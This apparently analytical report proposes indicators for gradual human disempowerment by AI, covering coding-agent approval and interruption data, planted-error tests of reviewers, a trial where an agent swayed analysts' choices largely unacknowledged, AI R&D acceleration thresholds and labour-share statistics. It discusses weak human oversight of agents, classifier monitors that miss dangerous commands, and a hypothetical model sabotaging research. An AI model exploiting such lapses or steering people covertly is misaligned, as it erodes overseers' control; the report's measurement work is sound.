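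The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding has been moving from the chat service to other channels, including Claude Code, which makes the chat figures hard to interpret on their own. Suppose people do 100 tasks by chat and fully delegate 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 move to a coding agent, the chat service's automation share falls from 50% to 29% (20 out of 70), although people delegate just as much as before.

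A higher automation share does not necessarily mean that people have lost power. A tenant who asks Claude to write a letter contesting an eviction has delegated the whole task but is better able to resist the landlord. In a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage records of about 9,700 people, those with more automated sessions were more likely to report that AI had made their skills more valuable, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. But people may lose a skill without noticing, and Anthropic acknowledges that the survey does not rule this out.

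### Approvals, interruptions and unattended runs

Coding agents produce more detailed records of supervision. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Full auto-approve lets it act without asking permission each time. The table includes both changes over time and comparisons between new and experienced users.

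| Measure | Earlier, or new users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

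Only the longest turns changed much in length. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

Experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but if experienced users' turns last longer, they could interrupt a larger share of turns and still interrupt less often per minute of AI work. For example, if a new user's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average three, a new user who interrupts 5% of turns does so once every 20 minutes, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% does so once every 33 minutes.

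The number of interruptions is also an imperfect measure of overrides. In 32% of interruptions, people gave missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. But users rejected 39% of plans for a whole task, so they had not simply stopped objecting.

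The approval rate covers only the permission requests that users still receive, and many users avoid some or all of them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

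On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier replaces the user in reviewing the agent's actions, sorting them into safe and risky. Approval rates from before and after that date cover different groups of users and different requests, so an analyst could not treat them as one series. Approval figures for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would have a similar problem because it also has an automatic review mode.

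### Better AI or less attention?

The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions by Anthropic's own staff could mean that Claude Code made fewer errors or that staff caught a smaller share of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

A fall in interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 per session could mean that the agent makes fewer errors or that people catch fewer of them. If each intervention corrects one error and people consistently catch 80% of errors, the agent's errors fell from 6.75 to about 4.1 per session. But if people have become careless and now catch only 40%, its errors rose to 8.25.

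Planted errors, like the wrong recommendations that test the insurer's clerks, can distinguish between these explanations. Dividing the number of real errors corrected by the share of planted errors caught gives an estimate of how many errors the AI makes. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays to check whether screeners report them.

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired a research vendor to run such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding exercise. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

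The result supports Anthropic's suspicion that many users approve requests out of habit, though the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline during a session looks like fatigue, but some of it could have occurred because people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests.

The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands but, as the developer Simon Willison points out, missed the other 11%. Even so, replacing human approval with the classifier seems to have been a sensible way to stop dangerous commands, although it was also a further delegation to AI. A warning system that counted every such delegation as a loss of control would often lead people back to a check that works badly.

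### When people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People also make the opposite mistake and reject output that is correct. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they often overrode its high-confidence predictions. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is good. Testers should plant both wrong recommendations and correct ones that look surprising, and count how often people reject each kind.

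Many important decisions have no single right answer, so planted errors cannot test them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin instead asked 50 analysts to evaluate a programme with a coding agent's help. The programme advised a fictional farming cooperative, as Turner (2026) recounts in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The analysts made four choices about method, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. They then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. For every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

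On the four choices about method, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. But its preferences on the earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

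When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A survey of professionals about who makes their decisions would probably have missed most of this influence. The Economic Index might have missed it too, because it can classify long discussions with an agent as working together even if the agent's preferences determine the outcome.

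Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it. The difference matters a great deal for an individual, since changing one's mind after a good argument is not a loss of control. Across a profession, either could have the same effect, because thousands of analysts who use the same model might all lean in its direction, whereas analysts who work alone lean in different directions.

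A company could repeat this test on a small share of real work, with its employees' consent, by randomly varying which of two reasonable options its AI system recommends. It could then measure the AI's influence as the difference between how often people choose an option when the AI recommends it and how often they choose it when the AI recommends the other. In the trial, that difference was 72 percentage points. If it grew from year to year while the decisions and the quality of the arguments stayed much the same, people would be deferring more to the AI.

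Tests with planted errors also take far less human time than checking everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. But frequent planted errors may make people more alert than usual, which is good for safety but would make the tests overstate ordinary attention. Organisations could vary how often they plant errors to measure this effect.

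### Which measures could support a warning system

The table grades the measures on whether outsiders can get the figures, how often they appear, how far back they go, and whether anyone can produce them without the AI company's help.

| Measure | Availability | Frequency | History | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment potential | Fair: published rates and rating instructions | Poor: a one-off study | Fair: about a year, for rated conversations only | Poor: requires private conversations |
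| Automation share | Fair: public reports, but not always an overall figure | Fair: several months between editions | Fair: 2025 onwards, with changes in method | Poor: requires the company's records |
| Approvals and skipped requests | Fair: occasional figures | Poor: irregular | Poor: a few months before the default changed | Fair: customers can keep their own logs |
| Interruptions and length of runs | Fair: one detailed study | Poor: irregular | Poor: a few months | Good: outsiders can use customers' logs |
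| Planted errors | Poor: one large test | Poor so far, but could be monthly | None | Good: any organisation can run them |
| Randomly varied recommendations | Poor: one small trial | Poor so far, but could be yearly | None | Good: any organisation can run them |

The measures with the longest histories depend most on Anthropic. As of mid-November, Anthropic had not updated the Economic Index's public dashboard since 26 June. The company decides what to count and when to publish, and it earns money when people delegate more. It published the planted-error results to explain a change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. That doesn't justify dismissing a result as unflattering as 13.6%, but others should repeat the test.

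Outsiders can already do some of this work. Sharma and colleagues released their rating instructions so that other AI companies could apply them to their own conversations. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, measured turn length and human involvement using records from Claude Code users, combined with data on how much software those users produced. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators monitor, among other things, how well people oversee the company's agents.

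Planted errors may be the easiest measure to make independent, because an industry body could pool insurers' results and publish the catch rate every quarter without AI companies' help. With 3,000 planted errors and a catch rate near 70%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, or somewhat more if results varied widely between firms. The body should use the same mix of easy and difficult errors each time, because otherwise a harder set would look like a fall in attention.

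## Indicators from organisations that hand work to AI

Approval logs and planted errors can show how closely people check an AI system's work, but not how much of an organisation's work AI does or whether the staff could still do it themselves. Answering those questions requires separating three quantities that people often confuse: capability (what AI systems can do), delegation (what an organisation gives them to do) and reversibility (whether people could take the work back). For example, an insurer might own a system that could settle every claim, but let it settle only the small ones and keep enough trained clerks to settle every claim by hand.

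Gradual disempowerment depends on how much work organisations delegate to AI and how easily they could take it back. AI capability matters mainly because it limits what they could delegate next. AI companies are a good place to look for evidence of all three, because they use their own systems heavily and several now publish figures on that use.

### How much could be delegated

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the time a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, horizons are doubling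 about every 3.6 months.

METR's graph does not show what work anyone has handed to AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. But an insurer, for example, would be unlikely to let a system settle claims if it failed half of its 27-hour tasks.

Success rates in real work are much lower. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, so they were near 50% success at about three hours rather than 27. The models, tasks and ways of estimating human time all differ, so the ninefold gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that capability is a very poor proxy for delegation. Time horizons are more useful for deciding what to monitor. For example, once models can handle tasks as long as a typical insurance claim, it makes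 sense to start recording whether people or AI decide claims.

### What AI companies hand over

OpenAI's 46% comes from the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) and is up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results also varied by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

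These figures are success rates for tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. If researchers delegated a third of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents with a 46% success rate would complete about 15% of all such tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from a fifth to half of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 32% to 50%, even though the agents are no better. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

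The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cannot be used to extend the series to earlier dates, because it counts a task as successful even if a person helped. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The edition also breaks down agents' output by type of work. High-level planning made up a minimal share, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

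That breakdown counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and tokens are a poor measure of influence. A recommendation to cancel a project might take a hundred tokens, while the code for an experiment might take a hundred thousand. AI could therefore come to shape most of a laboratory's decisions while planning remained a tiny part of the AI's output.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of the company's code changes in October still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Anthropic instead estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads. The Rundown AI puts the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

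| Company | Share done by AI | Share of what | What counts as done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% (October) | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents | The agent succeeded and nobody intervened |
| Google DeepMind | About 12% (October) | Code changes | Nobody had to steer or contribute |
| Anthropic | 26% (August) | Research and development, weighted by human working time | Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision |

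The companies count different things, so OpenAI does not necessarily delegate four times as much as DeepMind. A change like one that DeepMind's staff steered with a single sentence might count as led by Claude under Anthropic's definition. Each figure is useful only for following one company over time, provided the company keeps its definition fixed. Anthropic's measure has another weakness because Claude supplies some of the ratings, and a new version might rate the same work differently.

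### An alarm that has already sounded

Anthropic has also set an alarm threshold for the effect of AI on its own progress. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines two ways to reach it:

- **Replacement.** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
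- **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still more acceleration.

The earlier rate is the rate of progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to improve threefold a year, together they gave a ninefold gain each year. Doubling that rate gives a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year, rather than 18-fold.

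This alarm concerns speed, and a company could double its speed while people still made every important decision. But it is a rare example of a complete warning system inside an organisation that delegates to AI, with a defined event, an indicator, a threshold and planned responses. The responses include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems.

METR, an outside organisation, has also tested whether Anthropic is improving its models faster. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks until late October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main indicator was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9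 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution, the chance that the true rate was above 2 is close to even. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

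Anthropic's own statements changed over the same period. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

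On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the announcement came nearly four months late. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have more than doubled in between.

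The definition sensibly includes expectations, since a company that waited for proof of a doubling would raise the alarm only after the acceleration had happened. But nobody outside the company can check an expectation. The policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic has to be, so the same private estimate of just under 2 could justify either an alarm or silence. A rule based on probability would leave less room for choice. For example, Anthropic could commit to raising the alarm once the chance of a rate above 2 reaches 25%. METR's interval would have met that condition comfortably, even though its central estimate was below 2.

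A single threshold also gives people little time to prepare. In March 2025, Anthropic set an earlier threshold by separating the ability to automate entry-level AI research from the ability to cause dramatic acceleration. The July 2026 definition has no earlier threshold, though the policy suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible.

### Proposals for standard measures

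If every company used the same measures, analysts could compare companies and would notice when one quietly changed a definition. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest proposal, with 14 metrics. Some cover capability, including test scores and randomised comparisons of human and AI work. Others cover delegation, including how researchers spend their time, which permissions AI systems have, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.

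Chan and colleagues organise several of the metrics around the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Delegation can widen this gap, because agents that produce more code create more to review, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. Delegation can also narrow the gap, because it frees researchers' time for checking and agents leave fuller records than people do. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI-produced work were also rising.

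Anthropic proposes three measures: the share of research that AI leads, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The company says it included computing power because this is among the easiest inputs to verify (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate it from public sources. But an outsider who knows how many chips a company uses for research doesn't know whether people or agents choose the experiments.

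OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring capability by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Companies would agree on a series of loss limits, and no company would cross the next one until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. A company could therefore build a far better agent, and delegate far more to it, without changing its pretraining loss.

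Surveying staff takes less work, but the evidence from it has been disappointing. METR (2026) reviewed an internal survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party interview staff instead, using the same method at every company.

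| Proposal | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Capability, delegation and oversight | Companies would have to collect most of the data themselves |
| Anthropic | Delegation, oversight and computing power | Claude supplies some of the ratings |
| Pachocki's limits | Capability | Loss ignores later training |
| Redwood Research | Staff's estimates of their own productivity | People may misjudge how much AI helps them |

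Chan and colleagues' list is the most useful of these for detecting gradual disempowerment because it includes who takes part in important decisions. But most of the metrics they recommend companies start with would measure how far delegation has gone, not whether it could be undone. Their randomised comparisons come closest to testing this, if one group works without AI.

### Whether people could take the work back

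Capability has the most data, and independent evaluators test it regularly. There is some data on delegation, but companies choose what to publish. No AI company has published a direct test of reversibility in which staff tried to do their work without AI.

The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. This evidence is indirect, and people may exaggerate when the question is hypothetical, but it suggests that many would find it harder to lose the agents than to lose two in five of their colleagues.

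Another clue is a decline in human help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could improve other systems. This was probably efficient, but if everyone who used to answer questions moves to other work, the company will have nobody to ask when the agents are unavailable or wrong. Any organisation could easily record how many people can still help with a task that AI now does.

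OpenAI also carried out something like an accidental experiment on 7 August, when it restricted the use of its Astra model because of evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. The company could clearly stop using one model at short notice. However, its researchers switched to other AI models instead of going back to doing the work themselves, so the episode shows only that one AI system could replace another.

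If an AI company discovered that a model was sabotaging research, it would need people who could stop the model, work out what it had changed, and check its replacement without the suspect model's help. A yearly exercise covering just those tasks may be a better test for AI companies than a full return to human work. It would cost much less than having the whole company work without AI for a week, and failing it would be a more serious warning.

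### Reviewers and the growth of code

Software firms outside the AI laboratories also publish figures on delegation, usually the share of their code that AI writes. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review the AI-generated code.

As AI writes a larger share of code, the effect on reviewers depends greatly on whether people write less or AI adds more. If people write an amount H and AI writes a share s of the total, the total is H/(1 − s). If Google's developers wrote as much as before, a rise in s from 25% to 75% would triple the code to review, from 1.33H to 4H, and strain oversight. If the total stayed constant, reviewers would have no more to read, but developers would write only a third as much code themselves and get less practice.

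Firms could measure how much human review AI-written code gets by recording the hours people spend on it per thousand lines. If a team has 100 hours a week for review and its weekly output grows from 10,000 lines to 30,000, review time falls from ten hours per thousand lines to about three hours and twenty minutes. The decline would be harmless if AI tools checked routine matters as well as people do. The firm can test that by counting how many past serious defects reviewers missed, which is close to what Chan and colleagues call an oversight effectiveness retrospective.

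The volume of code is also a poor measure of how much useful work a firm has delegated. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers the case where the rest of a researcher's job is a bottleneck, using assumptions that some of his colleagues dispute. If coding takes up half the job, the other half can't go any faster, and every result needs both in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would only double the number of results. A firm that produces five times as much code either has changed how it works or is writing a lot of code that matters little.

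Targets make these figures still harder to interpret. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta aimed for AI agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Once managers expect a certain share, engineers have a reason to involve an agent in trivial changes, so the figure partly measures compliance with the target.

Mathematics provides a small public example of the burden on reviewers. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many with formal versions. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The work was public and mathematicians had a professional interest in checking it, whereas a firm's internal code rarely attracts so many readers.

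### Counting incidents

Outsiders can compile incident databases, so these may depend less on companies' own figures. But public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw heavily on news reports, so their counts vary with press attention, as counts of conflict deaths do.

The counts also rise with use, as the Loss of Control Observatory's do. The running time of OpenAI's agents increased elevenfold, which alone could multiply their incidents by eleven. Companies that monitor their agents more closely will also find more incidents, so a simple count would make the most careful company look the worst. A fairer measure would be incidents per million hours of agent work, compared between companies with similar monitoring.

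Researchers who count war deaths estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent lists, and the same method could work here. If one list has 100 incidents, the other has 80, and 40 appear on both, the second list includes 40% of the incidents on the first. If it also includes 40% of all incidents, the true total is 80/0.4, or 200. Statisticians used a more elaborate version for Peru's truth commission. But two databases that rely on the same newspapers are not independent, so they will share more cases than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. Pairing a news-based list with confidential reports from companies would work better.

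Even a complete list would reveal failures of delegation rather than its growth, which may produce no incidents at all.

### Who can check the figures

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR's work at Anthropic is the deepest outside check so far, and it shows both what access can achieve and what its limits are.

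METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. In return for access, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company used this right to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

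Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since details of how one laboratory accelerated could help others do the same. But readers cannot check much of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which is very important for judging whether progress will speed up further. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

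Less confrontational arrangements are possible. Anthropic plans to admit independent evaluators from several organisations, so its figures would not depend on one group's judgement. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry. This would protect each company's secrets but could hide one company that was far ahead of the rest. OpenAI has called for a legal requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

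Ordinary organisations should be easier to audit than AI developers, because figures on how much work they delegate to AI would seldom help a competitor build a more powerful AI. Financial auditors already sample insurers' records and could count how many of the sampled claims a person had examined. Regulators could do the same for banks, and trade unions could negotiate for access to the results.

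Before the results are known, the company and the evaluator can agree on a few figures that the company may not redact. At an AI laboratory, these might be the estimated rate of progress, its margin of error and the share of high-stakes decisions in which AI took part. At an insurer, they might be the human share of claims and the result of the latest week without AI. The company would then find it hard to withhold a bad result without openly breaking the agreement.

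## Indicators for economies and governments

An auditor can check whether an insurer's clerks still examine claims, but gradual disempowerment is ultimately about whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If they are right, researchers should be able to measure whether each dependency is weakening. Statistics offices already publish good figures for some of these dependencies, but there are none for others.

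### Labour's share of income

If AI systems replaced workers, a smaller share of income would go to workers' pay. The United States has two official measures of this share. One, which covers businesses outside farming and starts in 1947, reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The other divides all employees' wages and benefits by gross domestic income, which also includes profits, rents and taxes on products. It stood at 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of this income.

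Both figures come out within about two months of the end of the quarter, but the early estimates are rough. For the first quarter of 2026, Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the Bureau's measure, which the Bureau later lowered to 53.7%.

Most of the decline happened before today's AI. The Bureau's measure was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (chart in Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). So roughly 7 to 10 of the 11 points lost since 2000 had gone by about 2010, a dozen years before ChatGPT. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of a stable 60% comes from a different dataset, and the Bureau's measure stopped being stable early this century.

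Economists have proposed many other causes. GDN Online mentions weaker trade unions and globalisation. Some business owners also take their earnings as profit instead of wages to pay less tax. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared reports Zidar and Zwick's estimate that this explains about a third of the decline. Customs duties also lower labour's share, because they are part of the value of what businesses sell but go to the government. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, corrects for them and finds no decline since ChatGPT appeared.

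S&P Global (2026) calls AI a leading contributor to the fall in the labour share since the pandemic, partly because companies are spending on data centres instead of staff. But Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, quotes the economist Gregory Daco, who attributes the productivity gains behind the decline mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that the share had followed the business cycle much as before, and that reallocation within the economy had contributed about as much as in earlier declines. These findings favour an old trend over a new cause, though they cannot exclude a small effect of AI.

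### One year's fall, taken apart

Employees' pay and benefits made up 51.4% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and 49.6% a year later. Total income is about $33 trillion a year, so the 1.8-point fall equals about $590 billion a year. Pay may still have risen, because the fall means only that total income grew about 3.6% more than pay did.

Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are the most direct record of AI's part in this. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and 54,836 in the whole of 2025, according to a Taiwanese news report, 方 (2026), *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*. Suppose all 176,237 people lost their jobs, none found another, and their employers produced as much without them. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* puts total compensation at $16.1 trillion a year, or about $100,000 for each of the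 country's roughly 160 million jobs. At that rate, the lost pay comes to $17.6 billion, which is 0.05 percentage points of national income, or 3% of the fall. These assumptions all exaggerate the effect of the cuts, and some of the cuts fell outside the year in question.

AI could also have held down pay without firms announcing it. An economist at the bank ING told S&P Global that productivity gains from AI had allowed many firms to delay or reduce hiring. The table compares the job cuts with some other possible effects.

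| Effect | Points off labour's share | Part of the 1.8-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| All job cuts that employers blamed on AI | 0.05 | 3% |
| One million people whom firms would have hired without AI | 0.3 | 17% |
| Everyone's pay 1% lower than it would have been without AI | 0.5 | 28% |
| An extra $100 billion a year in customs duties, passed on in prices | 0.15 | 8% |
| A revision as large as the Bureau's for early 2026 | 0.4 | 22% |

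Only the first row counts anything related to AI. The other rows are hypothetical, but they show how easily these figures could obscure an effect of AI. An analyst can attribute about 3% of the fall to AI but has no good way to divide the rest among possible causes, so AI may have caused more than 3%.

AI can also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. When a chipmaker's profits soar because other companies are building data centres, total income rises and labour's share falls. The fall in the indicator would then reflect an investment boom rather than job losses.

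The count of job cuts blamed on AI is no better as a warning. Employers attributed about 13,300 cuts a month to AI from January to September but only 1,265 in October, and that drop surely does not reflect an equal fall in automation. Some employers may blame AI because it sounds better than poor sales. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that in November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he noted signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

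In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026) objects on different grounds, arguing that shareholders have not simply taken what workers lost. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68% and taxes on production and imports by 87%. Dividends and interest grew by only 52%, while the profits that companies kept for reinvestment grew by 168%. This is a reasonable reply to complaints about greedy shareholders, but it is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because managers, not households, decide how companies spend the profits they keep. Those managers are human for now, so the growth in retained profits would matter much more if managers left investment decisions to AI.

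### Taxes and spending

Governments also depend on wages for tax revenue. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US federal government raised about half of its revenue from personal income tax and a third from payroll taxes. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income on tax returns, so income and payroll taxes on wages supplied at most about two-thirds of federal revenue. The share is probably lower, because the richest taxpayers pay higher rates and earn more of their income from investments.

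The Treasury publishes monthly revenue totals within weeks, but separating wages from investment income requires data from tax returns, which take about two years to become available. The share of revenue from wages can also fall for reasons other than AI. Customs revenue more than doubled in 2025, which reduced the share. A stock-market boom also reduces it by increasing revenue from capital gains taxes.

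A government with a low share could neglect its citizens and still fund itself, but it won't necessarily do so. Norway gets much of its revenue from oil and gas but remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil.

People also influence the economy by choosing what to buy. Consumer spending could keep its large share of the American economy even if AI agents made everyone's choices, since households would still pay. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much AI systems spend unsupervised, and AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. No statistics office publishes any of these measures.

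Unsupervised spending by AI agents may be the easiest indicator to start with. Visa and Mastercard announced systems in 2025 for identifying purchases by AI agents, so the two companies could publish monthly totals that separate purchases a person confirmed from those no one did. These totals would miss most payments between companies, which usually go through banks.

### Decisions by the state

Several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. British government departments have to describe tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, the Netherlands has had a national register since 2022, and US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory. The 2024 US inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, over twice as many as the year before. Agencies marked 227 as affecting people's rights or safety.

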